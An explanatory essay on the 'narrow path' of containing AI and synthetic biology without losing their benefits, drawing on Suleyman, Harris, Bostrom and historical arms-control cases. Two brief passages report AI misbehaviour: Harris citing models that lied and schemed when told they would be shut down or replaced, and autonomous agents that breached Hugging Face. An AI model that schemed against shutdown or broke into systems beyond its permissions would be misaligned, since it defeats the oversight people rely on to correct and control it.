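# The narrow path: can powerful technology be contained without giving up its benefits?

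## What the narrow path is

The narrow path means controlling a powerful technology enough to prevent someone from doing enormous harm with it, but not so tightly that the controls become a tyranny. The phrase comes from *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, and Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher. They apply it mainly to AI and to synthetic biology, the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones. Others have since used the phrase, including the technology critic Tristan Harris and the campaign group ControlAI, which titled its policy plan *A Narrow Path*.

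Containing a powerful technology while keeping its benefits is hard because the benefit and the danger tend to come from the same capability. A machine that prints DNA to order is as useful to someone trying to build a pathogen as it is to a vaccine researcher, a property called dual use. AI is also a general-purpose technology, like electricity or computing, with uses in most parts of the economy, so nobody can list its good uses in advance and permit only those. And where one malicious user could cause a disaster, a control that reliably stops that user may have to apply to everyone else too.

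### Suleyman's terms

Suleyman and Bhaskar define containment as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". A society could have this ability without ever shutting anything down. Suleyman (2025) writes in *FROM THE PAGE*, an excerpt from the book's third chapter, that the ability extends to every stage of development and deployment, and in some circumstances includes stopping a technology from proliferating at all. Proliferation here means a technology's spread to more users as it gets cheaper and easier to use.

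Most people know the word "containment" from American policy toward the Soviet Union or from nuclear power, as the interviewer pointed out in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023). In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) takes from George Kennan, the diplomat associated with the Soviet policy, the idea of working through law, treaties and culture all at once. He drops the rivalry and seeks a balance of power between people and their tools. He also rejects the idea of keeping AI in a sealed box, though he thinks a few things, such as rogue malware and engineered pathogens, do belong in one.

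Suleyman uses "the containment problem" to mean the tendency of technologies to spread in waves and to have effects that nobody can predict or control. These effects can be harmful even when nobody intends harm. Thomas Edison intended the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, but most people wanted to play music on it. The makers of refrigerators did not intend to damage the ozone layer. Suleyman calls it a "revenge effect" when a technology works against its own purpose, and his examples include antibiotics that lose their power through overuse.

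The dilemma is the growing likelihood that both new technologies and their absence lead to catastrophe or dystopia. The narrow path is a possible balance between openness and closure that avoids both outcomes. The book's glossary describes the dilemma as a likelihood, which leaves room for such a path. In the first chapter, Suleyman also puts it more strongly, writing that sooner or later a powerful generation of technology leads humanity to one outcome or the other. If that were inevitable, there would be no path to look for, so the rest of his argument only makes sense if the dilemma is a likelihood.

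### The argument

Suleyman starts from history, arguing that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use and then spreads everywhere. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and around 1,000 fifty years later. Carl Benz had sold 69 cars eight years after he invented the first practical automobile, and a little over a century later the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. Suleyman calls nuclear weapons "a very partial and uneasy exception". Only the United States has used them in war, in 1945, and arsenals are well below their 1980s peak, but he points to the thousands of warheads still in place, the states that keep trying to build them and a long record of close calls. His list of examples has a selection problem, though, because people call a technology foundational when it has spread, so a survey of foundational technologies will include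 few that didn't.

The spread of powerful technology brings the risk of catastrophe, including enormous cyberattacks, automated wars and engineered pandemics. Suleyman and Bhaskar grant that each may be unlikely but argue that the harm would be so great that even a slim chance is urgent. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Suleyman described how this could happen. He said that if developers keep open-sourcing every new generation of the most advanced models, small groups or even individuals may end up with "state-like powers". He was referring to future generations of models, not the ones then in use. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, making it an "open-weight" model, anyone can run or modify it and nobody can recall it.

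In his book, Suleyman describes a university seminar he attended shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. An unnamed professor showed that a DNA synthesizer small enough for a garage bench cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, and concluded that a single person today likely "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The audience squirmed and objected. Suleyman attributes their reaction to what he calls pessimism aversion, the habit of looking away from dark possibilities. That may explain some of it, but one objection was that such diseases would be difficult to create, and describing the objectors' mood doesn't answer that factual point.

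As the equipment gets cheaper, a government has to watch more people to be sure that nobody misuses it, and Suleyman expects some countries to do that. He describes a drift toward a global system in which the authorities watch everyone all the time and justify it by the worst thing that could happen. The dystopia in his dilemma is therefore largely a reaction to the threat of catastrophe, and surveillance becomes easier to defend as the catastrophe becomes more believable.

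People could give the technology up through a moratorium, an agreed halt to some work for a fixed time or until a condition is met, or through relinquishment, the deliberate abandonment of a technology or a line of research. Suleyman thinks moratoriums are unlikely to hold, because states and companies will not unilaterally surrender something of such strategic and commercial value. He also argues that a ban is itself dangerous, since technologically stagnant societies have been unstable and prone to collapse. The opening chapter gives no cases to support this claim, though his dilemma depends on it. Without it, abstaining would require sacrifices and be politically hard, but it would not lead to disaster. A society that stops inventing also differs from one that declines a single line of research, so the fate of the first is weak evidence about the second.

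That leaves a path in between, and Suleyman thinks the chance of staying on it shrinks as the technology gets cheaper, more powerful and more widespread. Presumably he means that this happens by default, because if the chance shrank whatever anyone did, no plan would help for long.

### "Not possible" and "must be possible"

Chapter 1 of the book is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and chapter 13 is titled "Containment Must Be Possible". A reviewer in Raspberry Pi Official Magazine was unimpressed that Suleyman's solution is the same containment he dismissed at the start.

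He means both, in different ways. "Not possible" is a forecast based on the historical record and on present incentives: states compete, the financial rewards are huge, and researchers share their work openly. By "must be possible" he means that containment is necessary. In an interview for Roland Berger's *AI and society*, he said that containment looks almost impossible in many respects but that people have to keep going regardless. In the book he writes that he would love to be wrong about how hard it is.

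This clears him of contradiction, but needing containment is no evidence that it is possible. Suleyman gives a better reply in his 2024 essay, where he asks for less. He wants to keep the technology safe and under control, without stopping it, and to keep humanity "capable, at the limit, of saying no". History gives us reason to doubt that societies can halt the spread of a valuable technology, but much less reason to doubt that they can make one safer as it spreads. Cars and aircraft went everywhere, and both became far less dangerous. But saying no to a technology that is already cheap and everywhere would take the same power to stop proliferation that, on Suleyman's own account, societies have almost never had. The modest version of containment therefore avoids the historical objection only as long as nobody needs to say no.

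### Harris's two axes

In *The Narrow Path*, a TED talk given in Vancouver on 9 April 2025, Harris (2025) presents the same problem as a graph, for AI alone. The horizontal axis, which he calls "Let It Rip", represents decentralising power over AI. Developers publish their models, governments deregulate, every business and laboratory gets the full benefit, and a developing country can have a model trained on its own language and culture. The probable result is chaos, with floods of deepfakes and fraud, more attacks on critical infrastructure, and bad actors doing dangerous things in biology. The vertical axis, "Lock It Down", represents keeping AI in the hands of a few trusted players under heavy regulation, as with dangerous biology labs. This would probably lead to dystopia. Like Suleyman, Harris worries about surveillance states, but he also worries about companies, and asks whom anyone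 would trust with a million times more power than everybody else.

With two axes, a society can suffer both chaos and dystopia at once, a possibility that the image of a path hides. This could happen if a handful of firms or states hold the strongest systems while weaker but still dangerous ones circulate freely. Suleyman and Bhaskar expect something similar, a wave that centralises and decentralises power at the same time. A compromise between openness and closure therefore does not guarantee safety, although it would be sensible if the two were ends of a single line and each step away from chaos were a step toward dystopia. Harris's answer is that power should come with responsibility at every level. This is more a principle than a design, although he does offer some first measures, such as product liability for AI developers and protection for whistleblowers.

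Harris also makes an argument against fatalism that applies well to Suleyman's chapter title. He argues that people who believe a technology is inevitable build it because they think somebody else will if they don't, which helps make the belief true. He would have them say "difficult" instead of "inevitable". He points to the nuclear test ban treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, as cases where countries escaped something that had looked unavoidable, though he concedes that AI is much harder than either.

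Partway through the talk, Harris adds that everything he has said about distributing power "assumes that AI's power is controllable". He doubts that it reliably is, and mentions models that lied and schemed when told they would be shut down or replaced. If he is right, a society could divide the power perfectly among its members and still come to harm, because the systems would not be doing what any of them wanted.

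### Containing a technology and containing a system

Suleyman has increasingly used "containment" for this other problem. In a post on X on 7 January 2026, he described it as setting boundaries on an AI system, restricting its agency and enforcing those limits (*You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*, NDTV Profit, 2026). He distinguished this from alignment, the effort to make AI systems reflect human values and act in humanity's interests, and argued that containment has to come first because alignment without enforceable limits is little more than "asking nicely".

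He had already used the narrower sense in a 2025 essay for Project Syndicate, where he wrote of "a careful path" toward a contained and value-aligned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance across nearly all tasks. The narrower sense also fits the "humanist superintelligence" that his company, Microsoft AI, says it is building. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes this as advanced AI that stays within limits and tends toward particular domains.

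Containing a technology means limiting who has it, while containing a system means keeping it under control, and either can fail without the other. A developer may keep its most advanced system to itself and still lose control of it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of autonomous agents had breached Hugging Face, which runs a platform for open-source AI developers (Financial Express, *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI's 'Hugging Face' incident*). The problem was control of the agents, not the spread of the technology to new users. Suleyman told CNBC that September that controlling such systems would be "a really, really big challenge".

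One laboratory could keep its own system within perfect limits while a competitor publishes a comparable model with open weights, and anyone who downloads that model can try to remove its built-in limits. Good engineering at one company therefore protects a society only if every developer with a comparable system also keeps it within limits. Getting them all to do so is containment in the book's sense, so Suleyman's newer usage doesn't avoid the older problem.

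### What a path would have to do

A narrow path has to prevent catastrophe, keep the technology's benefits, avoid oppression, and last. Each of these is fairly easy to achieve alone. A total ban, if it held, would prevent catastrophe but lose the benefits. Universal monitoring might prevent catastrophe and keep the benefits, but few people would want to live in the resulting society.

Preventing catastrophe demands more than ordinary regulation does. In most industries, a licensing scheme that 99 in 100 laboratories obey would count as a success, but it may not be enough for a technology where one failure can kill millions. If a society is resilient, meaning it can withstand a harm and recover from it, controls can be imperfect and less intrusive because safety doesn't depend entirely on them.

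The requirement to preserve benefits is vaguer. Suleyman and Bhaskar's definition of the narrow path mentions only catastrophe and dystopia. Benefits appear in their account of the dilemma, where giving up the technology would leave people without medical treatments, clean energy and food they will badly need. This suggests that a path may sacrifice some uses of a technology if it keeps the important ones, but the definition gives no way to tell how much sacrifice is too much.

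Lasting may be the hardest of the four, given Suleyman's starting point. Many controls work through a choke point, a scarce input or supplier through which somebody can slow a technology down, and they weaken as the input stops being scarce. Suspicion will undo agreements between rivals unless each side can check that the other is complying, a task known as verification. Suleyman regards containment as a process that never ends, so people would have to keep to the path indefinitely. A plan that holds for only five years could still be worth adopting if people use those years to make the next five safer, but its proponents would have to explain how.

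## Judging how hard a technology is to contain

People who think nobody can contain AI or synthetic biology give several reasons. One is that costs are falling, which suggests that a control will work for a while and then fail. Another is rivalry between states, which suggests that nobody will impose the control in the first place. To judge how hard a particular technology is to contain, one has to know which of these problems it has.

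### Falling cost

Suleyman and Bhaskar describe a loop in which demand for a technology leads producers to improve it, its cost falls, and the lower cost increases demand. They cite the economist William Nordhaus, who calculated that the amount of labour that produced 54 minutes of good light in the eighteenth century now produces more than fifty years of it. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $1 billion in 2003 to well under $1,000 by 2022.

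The cheaper a technology is, the more people a government has to watch, and the harder each of them is to detect. A uranium enrichment plant is a large industrial site, whereas a DNA synthesizer fits in a garage.

Still, a technology has many inputs, and one of them can get much cheaper without making the dangerous result any easier to achieve. A one-kilotonne explosion releases about as much energy as 1.2 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost under $60,000 at a wholesale price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. But nobody can buy a nuclear weapon for that, because the known designs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which take big plants to make and skills that people mostly learn by doing the work. Similarly, reading DNA is different from writing it, and writing it is different from producing a working pathogen. Containment depends on the input that stays hardest to get, so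 a steep fall in the price of another input can make a technology seem harder to contain than it is.

### How fast a fixed AI capability gets cheaper

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the AI input that people most often propose to control. It is measured in FLOP. The most advanced models need more of it every year, and Suleyman and Bhaskar report a rise of nine orders of magnitude in under ten years. But researchers keep finding better ways to train, so the compute needed to reach any given level of performance falls every year.

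Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor k each year. After t years, a developer needs 1/kᵗ of the original amount. The requirement has fallen tenfold when kᵗ = 10, so t = 1/log₁₀(k).

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) analysed over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That makes k about 2.8, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. The first row below is close to the central estimate. The other two rows assume faster progress.

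| Yearly factor k | Years for a tenfold fall | Years for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

If a dangerous capability first appeared in a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, only a few states and companies could afford to train it. The cost would fall to $10 million, which a great many organisations could afford, in a little over four years at k = 3 and in about twenty months at k = 16. Better chips shorten these times further. If a dollar also buys 30% more computation each year, k = 3 becomes 3.9 in money terms, and a tenfold fall in cost takes 1.7 years instead of 2.1.

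This is a serious problem for any law that applies only to models above a fixed amount of training compute. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each time they did, the law would apply to more people, most of them harmless.

The calculation treats k as a constant, which it isn't. Researchers reduce the compute needed by running experiments, which use a lot of compute, and by training smaller models on the output of larger ones. A restriction on the largest models would therefore probably slow this reduction, though it is hard to say by how much. Ho and colleagues also measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a specific dangerous skill may fall faster or slower than the compute needed for text prediction.

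Downloading a model is a quicker way to get a capability than training one, and the downloader pays only for the computers to run it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months. Because the measures differ, it is risky to read the two figures as a trend, and the second is now a year old. But either lag is shorter than the 2.1 years it takes training costs to fall tenfold at k = 3.

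How fast an AI capability spreads may depend less on falling costs than on whether a handful of developers decide to publish. That would make containment more feasible, because developers can change their decisions. But containment would also be fragile, because a single developer with a comparable model could undo it by publishing.

### The four features

Almost every successful technology gets cheaper. Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that AI and synthetic biology have four other features that make containment harder: asymmetry, hyper-evolution, omni-use and autonomy.

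Asymmetry means that a small group can affect a whole society. Gervet, in notes on the book, compares this to the internet, where one person can already broadcast to the world, and imagines one person being able to act on the world too. The danger comes from combining asymmetry with falling cost. Suppose each person who has a technology has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. If 1,000 people have it, the chance of a catastrophe each year is about 1%. If a million do, it's over 99.9%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that people act independently and that defences don't improve as the technology spreads. But it shows why someone who trusts nearly everyone can still oppose making the technology available to all.

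Hyper-evolution is improvement at the speed of software. Suleyman and Bhaskar think this speed is spreading to the physical world, and cite an AI system that searched 100 million molecules in 2020 to find a new antibiotic, halicin. Legislation takes years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models to a law designed around particular uses. They managed to do so, which shows that speed doesn't make law useless, but a law that names specific products will quickly become outdated.

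Suleyman and Bhaskar use "omni-use" to mean something broader than "dual-use", a term they associate with technologies that have both civilian and military applications. An omni-use technology has so many purposes that restricting it interferes with much of the economy. This increases the disruption caused by containment more than it lowers the chance of success. Generality alone wouldn't stop a government that was willing to accept the disruption.

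They regard autonomy as the only really new feature. Every technology is somewhat asymmetric and has more than one use, but older ones did nothing without a person operating them. Limiting who holds a technology is less useful if it can act on its own. A laboratory may never give a new organism it has made to anyone, but the organism may still escape and reproduce. For AI, the problem is how to contain the system itself.

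These features are tendencies that a technology can have to different degrees. Asymmetry and autonomy make a failure of control more harmful, while hyper-evolution and omni-use make control slower and more expensive. A technology with all four is hard to contain because the authorities must quickly achieve almost perfect control over something that nearly everyone uses.

### Why people keep building

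Even if a technology could be controlled, someone would have to want to control it. Suleyman and Bhaskar call the incentives against control "unstoppable" and list five: competition between great powers, a research culture that rewards openness, profit, the need to solve global problems, and ego.

The main example of competition is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Its victories over the best human players were called China's "Sputnik moment" for AI, after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. China now has a national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its research spending rose from 12% of America's to 90% by 2020. Openness matters for recruitment, as DeepMind found early on that leading researchers chose where to work partly by whether they could publish. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway illustrates the role of profit. Its promoters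 forecast 250 passengers a day when it opened in 1830, and a month later it was carrying 1,200 a day. This attracted investors, and a railway boom followed.

Even cautious people have a reason to continue, because problems such as climate change and food supply need solutions. Ego is also a motive, since scientists like to be first, though it is harder to measure.

Suleyman and Bhaskar concede that a determined government could restrain most of these incentives by limiting research, clamping down on companies and frustrating ambitious individuals. But it can't remove its foreign rivals. Their case that the incentives are unstoppable therefore depends mainly on the first, rivalry between states, because a government that fears its rivals will not want to use its power over the other four.

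However, an incentive to build a technology is not always an incentive to let it spread. A state that fears its rivals wants to build the technology itself and keep it from them. Suleyman and Bhaskar attribute the containment of nuclear weapons to a deliberate policy of the nuclear powers, helped by the weapons' cost and complexity, and those powers were bitter rivals. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips for similar reasons. Profit can also limit spread, because a company that sells access to a model has a reason not to give the model away. Rivalry and profit are therefore strong evidence that people will keep building more powerful AI, but weaker evidence that everyone will end up with it. The argument that it will spread to everyone depends more on the culture of openness than Suleyman and Bhaskar's emphasis on geopolitics suggests.

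### Learning too late

Some technologies become hard to contain because nobody had a reason to contain them earlier. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody can foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are obvious, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

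Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, followed this pattern closely. General Motors laboratories discovered Freon, DuPont's brand of CFC, in the 1920s. Freon was cheap and nontoxic, which made it a better refrigerant than the early alternatives. Manufacturers later used it in aerosol sprays, in foam insulation and to clean metal parts in electronics (Maxwell 1997). Chemists didn't publish the theory that CFCs destroy ozone until 1974, so anyone who tried to restrict Freon in 1930 would have been opposing a safety improvement.

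But governments did later restrict CFCs, so the dilemma doesn't rule out late control. Since people will often be wrong about a new technology, Collingridge recommended choosing options that are easy to correct afterwards and avoiding commitments that are hard to reverse. For AI, that would favour a model that runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can change or withdraw it, over one with published weights.

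AI is also unusual in that many of its developers warn about catastrophic harm before it has happened. This makes the early half of the dilemma less severe than it was for CFCs, but doesn't remove it. The warnings are predictions, and experts disagree about them, so a government that acts early must do so without evidence that would persuade most of its opponents. Hyper-evolution makes this worse by shortening the time between when the evidence is poor and when the technology is in wide use.

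### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The most general argument that containment is hopeless comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which he proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). According to this conjecture, if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide.

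The conjecture is plausible because there are usually several ways to reach an important capability. If a government closes one laboratory, another may develop the capability, and if every laboratory gives up one method, progress in neighbouring fields may reveal an easier one. On this view, it is not a stable option to give up one important capability permanently while continuing the rest of science.

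The conjecture claims less than it may seem to. It applies only if development efforts as a whole don't stop. It concerns whether humanity obtains a capability, not how many people have it, so it would hold even if only two governments ever had some technology. It also sets no deadline. A delay of fifty or five hundred years would be consistent with it, so no capability that people have so far failed to obtain can count as a counterexample, which makes the conjecture hard to test.

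Someone can accept Bostrom's conjecture and still support a moratorium if its purpose is to gain time. The conjecture is a bigger problem for relinquishment, which has to last forever to succeed.

### Questions to ask of a technology

In chapter 13 of their book, Suleyman and Bhaskar turn these considerations into questions for judging how easy a technology is to contain. The rows below follow their questions, but the answers are rough judgements and not theirs.

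| Question | Nuclear weapons | Ozone-depleting chemicals | DNA synthesis | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it specific or general-purpose? | Specific | A few industrial uses | General within biology | General across the economy |
| Is it moving from atoms to bits? | No | No | Partly: designs are digital, products physical | Yes, though it runs on physical chips |
| Are price and complexity falling? | Slowly | Already cheap before controls | Quickly for the machines, less so for the skills | Quickly for any fixed capability |
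| Are there viable alternatives? | Partly: conventional forces, alliances | Some candidates early, many more from 1988 | Few, though laboratories can order DNA instead of printing it | Narrower systems for some uses |
| Can a small group do vast harm? | Yes, if it can get a weapon | No, the harm accumulates from many users | Yes, through a pathogen | Potentially |
| Can it act autonomously? | No | No | The machine can't, but an organism can reproduce | Increasingly |
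| Does it give a large strategic advantage? | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |
| Does it favour offence or defence? | Offence, though states use it to deter | Neither | Both | Both, and the balance is disputed |
| Are there resource or engineering limits? | Yes, above all fissile material | Yes, production needs chemical plants | Some: supplies and expertise | Yes for training, few for copying |

Ozone-depleting chemicals look easy to contain on nearly every row, while DNA synthesis and frontier AI look hard to contain on most. Nuclear weapons give an enormous strategic advantage and can do vast harm, so counting bad answers would make them look harder to contain than they have been. The limit on fissile material seems to have mattered more than several other rows together. The questions have no weights, and assigning them would be difficult because a single severe bottleneck may be enough to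 make containment possible, and containment may fail if that bottleneck disappears.

The CFC row can mislead. Containing CFCs seems to owe a lot to the availability of alternatives, but people disagree about whether the alternatives came before the regulation or because of it. Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) sets out the view that the advances that proved the alternatives viable all came after governments had decided on 50% cuts, and that the threat of regulation motivated the work. A reply in *Lost in ozone again* (2011) calls this overstated. DuPont had identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, before the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Dialogue Earth also traces the work on alternatives to the 1970s, but says the threat of regulation helped to motivate it.

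These accounts conflict less than they seem to. DuPont could have known in 1976 that a chemical might replace Freon in a refrigerator, even if industry didn't show until after 1987 that it could replace CFCs in each of their uses at a reasonable cost. An answer of "no alternatives" in the table may therefore mean that nobody has yet had a strong reason to develop any. How containable a technology is depends partly on earlier policy.

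It also helps to ask the questions about each stage of a technology instead of the whole. Few organisations can train a frontier model, because training takes huge numbers of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, but the finished model can be copied onto a hard drive. In biology, ordering a short piece of DNA is routine, while assembling a working virus from such pieces and growing it takes skill. A technology with one hard stage may be possible to contain at that stage, as long as nobody gives away what the stage produces.

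### Is any of this inevitable?

Harris objects to the word "inevitable" because believing it helps to make it true. As a test, he asks whether the laws of physics would push AI into society on its current course if nobody on Earth wanted that. They wouldn't. Mitcham and Fuchs make a related complaint in their review of *The Coming Wave*, saying that professional historians of technology would find its central metaphor of a wave simplistic. The metaphor leaves out the people who fund, design and buy technologies, since a wave arrives whatever anyone does.

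Even the steadiest trends depend on such choices. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern considers how a powerful organisation could hold back progress in computer chips, for example by withholding research subsidies, regulating the industry, or imposing penalties up to military action. He also points out the enormous harm this would do, since processing power would become more expensive for everyone who uses it, even the makers of small embedded processors. Societies could therefore slow the fall in the cost of computing, but they have mostly had good reasons not to.

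But Harris's test is too easy to pass. A result that nobody wants can still come about if each person wants to take the step that leads there. Agriculture seems to have made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years, yet it could spread without anyone choosing that outcome for the species. A better test is whether each actor's incentives can change, which depends on the kind of competition they are in.

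Suppose two states each choose between racing to build a dangerous technology and holding back. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Gervet invokes in describing the arms race. Convincing both states that the race is insane won't help, since each may agree and still do better by racing.

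Now suppose that a state racing alone gets only 2, because the technology is likely to escape its control and harm the winner too. Holding back is then the better choice for a state that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. In this second game, the result depends on what each state believes about the other, so fatalism is self-fulfilling. Harris wants a situation in which "everyone knows that everyone knows" that the current path is unacceptable, and that would help here. The strength of his reply therefore depends on whether the leaders of rival states believe that winning the race would be bad for them. Some AI researchers think it would be, but a leader who expects to control the technology will act as in the first game.

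States can also change the payoffs by penalizing racing or by using inspections that make it hard to race in secret. That requires an agreement, which is much easier to imagine among a few large developers than among everybody who can afford a DNA synthesizer. Harris says that the United States and China coordinated to prevent the editing of human embryos for designer babies. Yet in 2018, as Suleyman and Bhaskar recount, a scientist in China produced twin girls from embryos he had edited. The norm survived and the damage was limited to a few people, but if he had been working on a pathogen, he might have harmed many more on his own.

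Incentives also take time to change, and the objection to inevitability is weakest for AI on this point. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol thirteen years after the first published warning about CFCs in 1974. CFCs did not become more dangerous per kilogram during that time. If the compute needed for a fixed AI capability fell threefold each year for thirteen years, it would end up about 1.6 million times smaller. The decline may well stop before then, but a treaty that took as long as Montreal would have to control a technology within reach of far more people than when negotiations began.

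## What past attempts to contain technology achieved

Six of the best-known attempts by governments and scientists to restrain dangerous technologies concern nuclear weapons, biological weapons, recombinant DNA, ozone-depleting chemicals, the editing of human embryos, and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The results were mixed. None of the six attempts worked completely, including the ones people usually call successes, so it matters how much got past the restraints and how much harm it did.

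### Nuclear weapons

The first plan for containing nuclear weapons, proposed in March 1946 by advisers to the US Secretary of State, would have given an international Atomic Development Authority a worldwide monopoly in most areas of atomic energy. According to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the plan relied less on inspections than on the authority's ownership of the facilities and materials for making weapons. Ownership makes cheating easier to recognise. If no country may mine uranium for itself, inspectors can treat any national uranium mine as a violation without working out what it's for.

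Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June, which added a rule that no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War*, the plan would have stopped the Soviet programme while leaving the United States with decisive superiority until the details were settled. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

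Secrecy didn't work much better. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, two of which cover attempts to keep nuclear knowledge from spreading. Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, found that the physicist Leo Szilard had limited or ambiguous success in persuading his colleagues to keep their fission research secret. The philosopher Toby Ord described how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

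The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, required less than the Baruch Plan. Five states could keep their weapons if they promised to pursue disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, accepted inspections, and got access to civilian nuclear technology. In a study covered by Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping other countries out. They blame the failure of the Baruch Plan on its unfairness to the Soviet Union. The NPT is also very unequal, but its terms favor both superpowers.

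In March 1963, when there were four nuclear states, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine. According to RBC's *В SIPRI спрогнозировали рост ядерных арсеналов в мире*, the NPT recognises five of them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested weapons later. Israel is the ninth, though there is no reliable evidence that it has tested one.

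Kennedy was describing what might happen if arms control failed, so the gap between his numbers and the real ones doesn't show what this particular treaty achieved, though people often use it that way. American alliances also gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb, and American pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The treaty probably helped, but it's hard to say how much.

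Efforts to contain nuclear weapons had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Civilian uses of nuclear technology survived, and today nuclear medicine is widely used and about thirty countries have power reactors.

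The NPT has done less to restrain the states that already had nuclear weapons. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2026 it had 12,187, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*, but the institute expects the number to start rising. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. At their five-yearly review in May, the NPT's members failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *Nuclear weapons re-emerge as a means of state power* (2026).

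### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but allows work on pathogens for protective and other peaceful purposes. The United States had renounced its programme in 1969, partly because officials thought that germs were unreliable weapons and that nuclear weapons already deterred attack.

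The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

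The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme ever known for well over a decade in violation of the treaty that banned it. Some former Soviet officials have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too. If they did, the lack of inspections did harm both by letting the Soviet Union cheat and by leaving the United States unable to prove that it had stopped its own programme.

In the 1990s, diplomats tried to add an inspection system to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss violators and expose commercial and defence secrets. Violations were indeed hard to detect, because a factory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and biology has no material as rare or as incriminating as enriched uranium.

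The Biological Weapons Convention may still have helped. Governments no longer boast of biological weapons, and a state that wants them has to hide the work, which makes it harder to recruit scientists and train soldiers. But most armies had little use for such weapons anyway. The treaty hardly hindered peaceful biology because it restricts purposes and leaves most research alone, though this also makes cheating easy to hide.

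### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Some worried that this could create new infectious organisms. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. Almost all scientists seem to have complied.

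About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They ended the general halt and agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk, but kept postponing the most worrying ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as no evidence of harm appeared. American regulators approved human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria in October 1982.

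The moratorium lasted about seven months, and the strictest rules lasted a few years. There were minor breaches. In 1977, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, working on the rat insulin gene, used a biological material that the NIH hadn't yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the resulting samples and repeated the work with an approved material.

Recombinant DNA is the most encouraging of the six cases for keeping a technology's benefits, since patients got insulin made with it eight years after the letter. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The field was small, much of its money came from one agency, and the scientists who agreed to stop expected to start again soon. Hardly any industry existed to object, as Genentech, which developed the insulin, was founded only in 1976. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that voluntary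 measures can help early coordination on AI, but that frontier AI gives developers too much reason to defect.

The feared organisms never appeared. The precautions may have prevented an accident, but the early experiments were probably much safer than people thought. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can coordinate, but weaker evidence that they can contain something truly dangerous.

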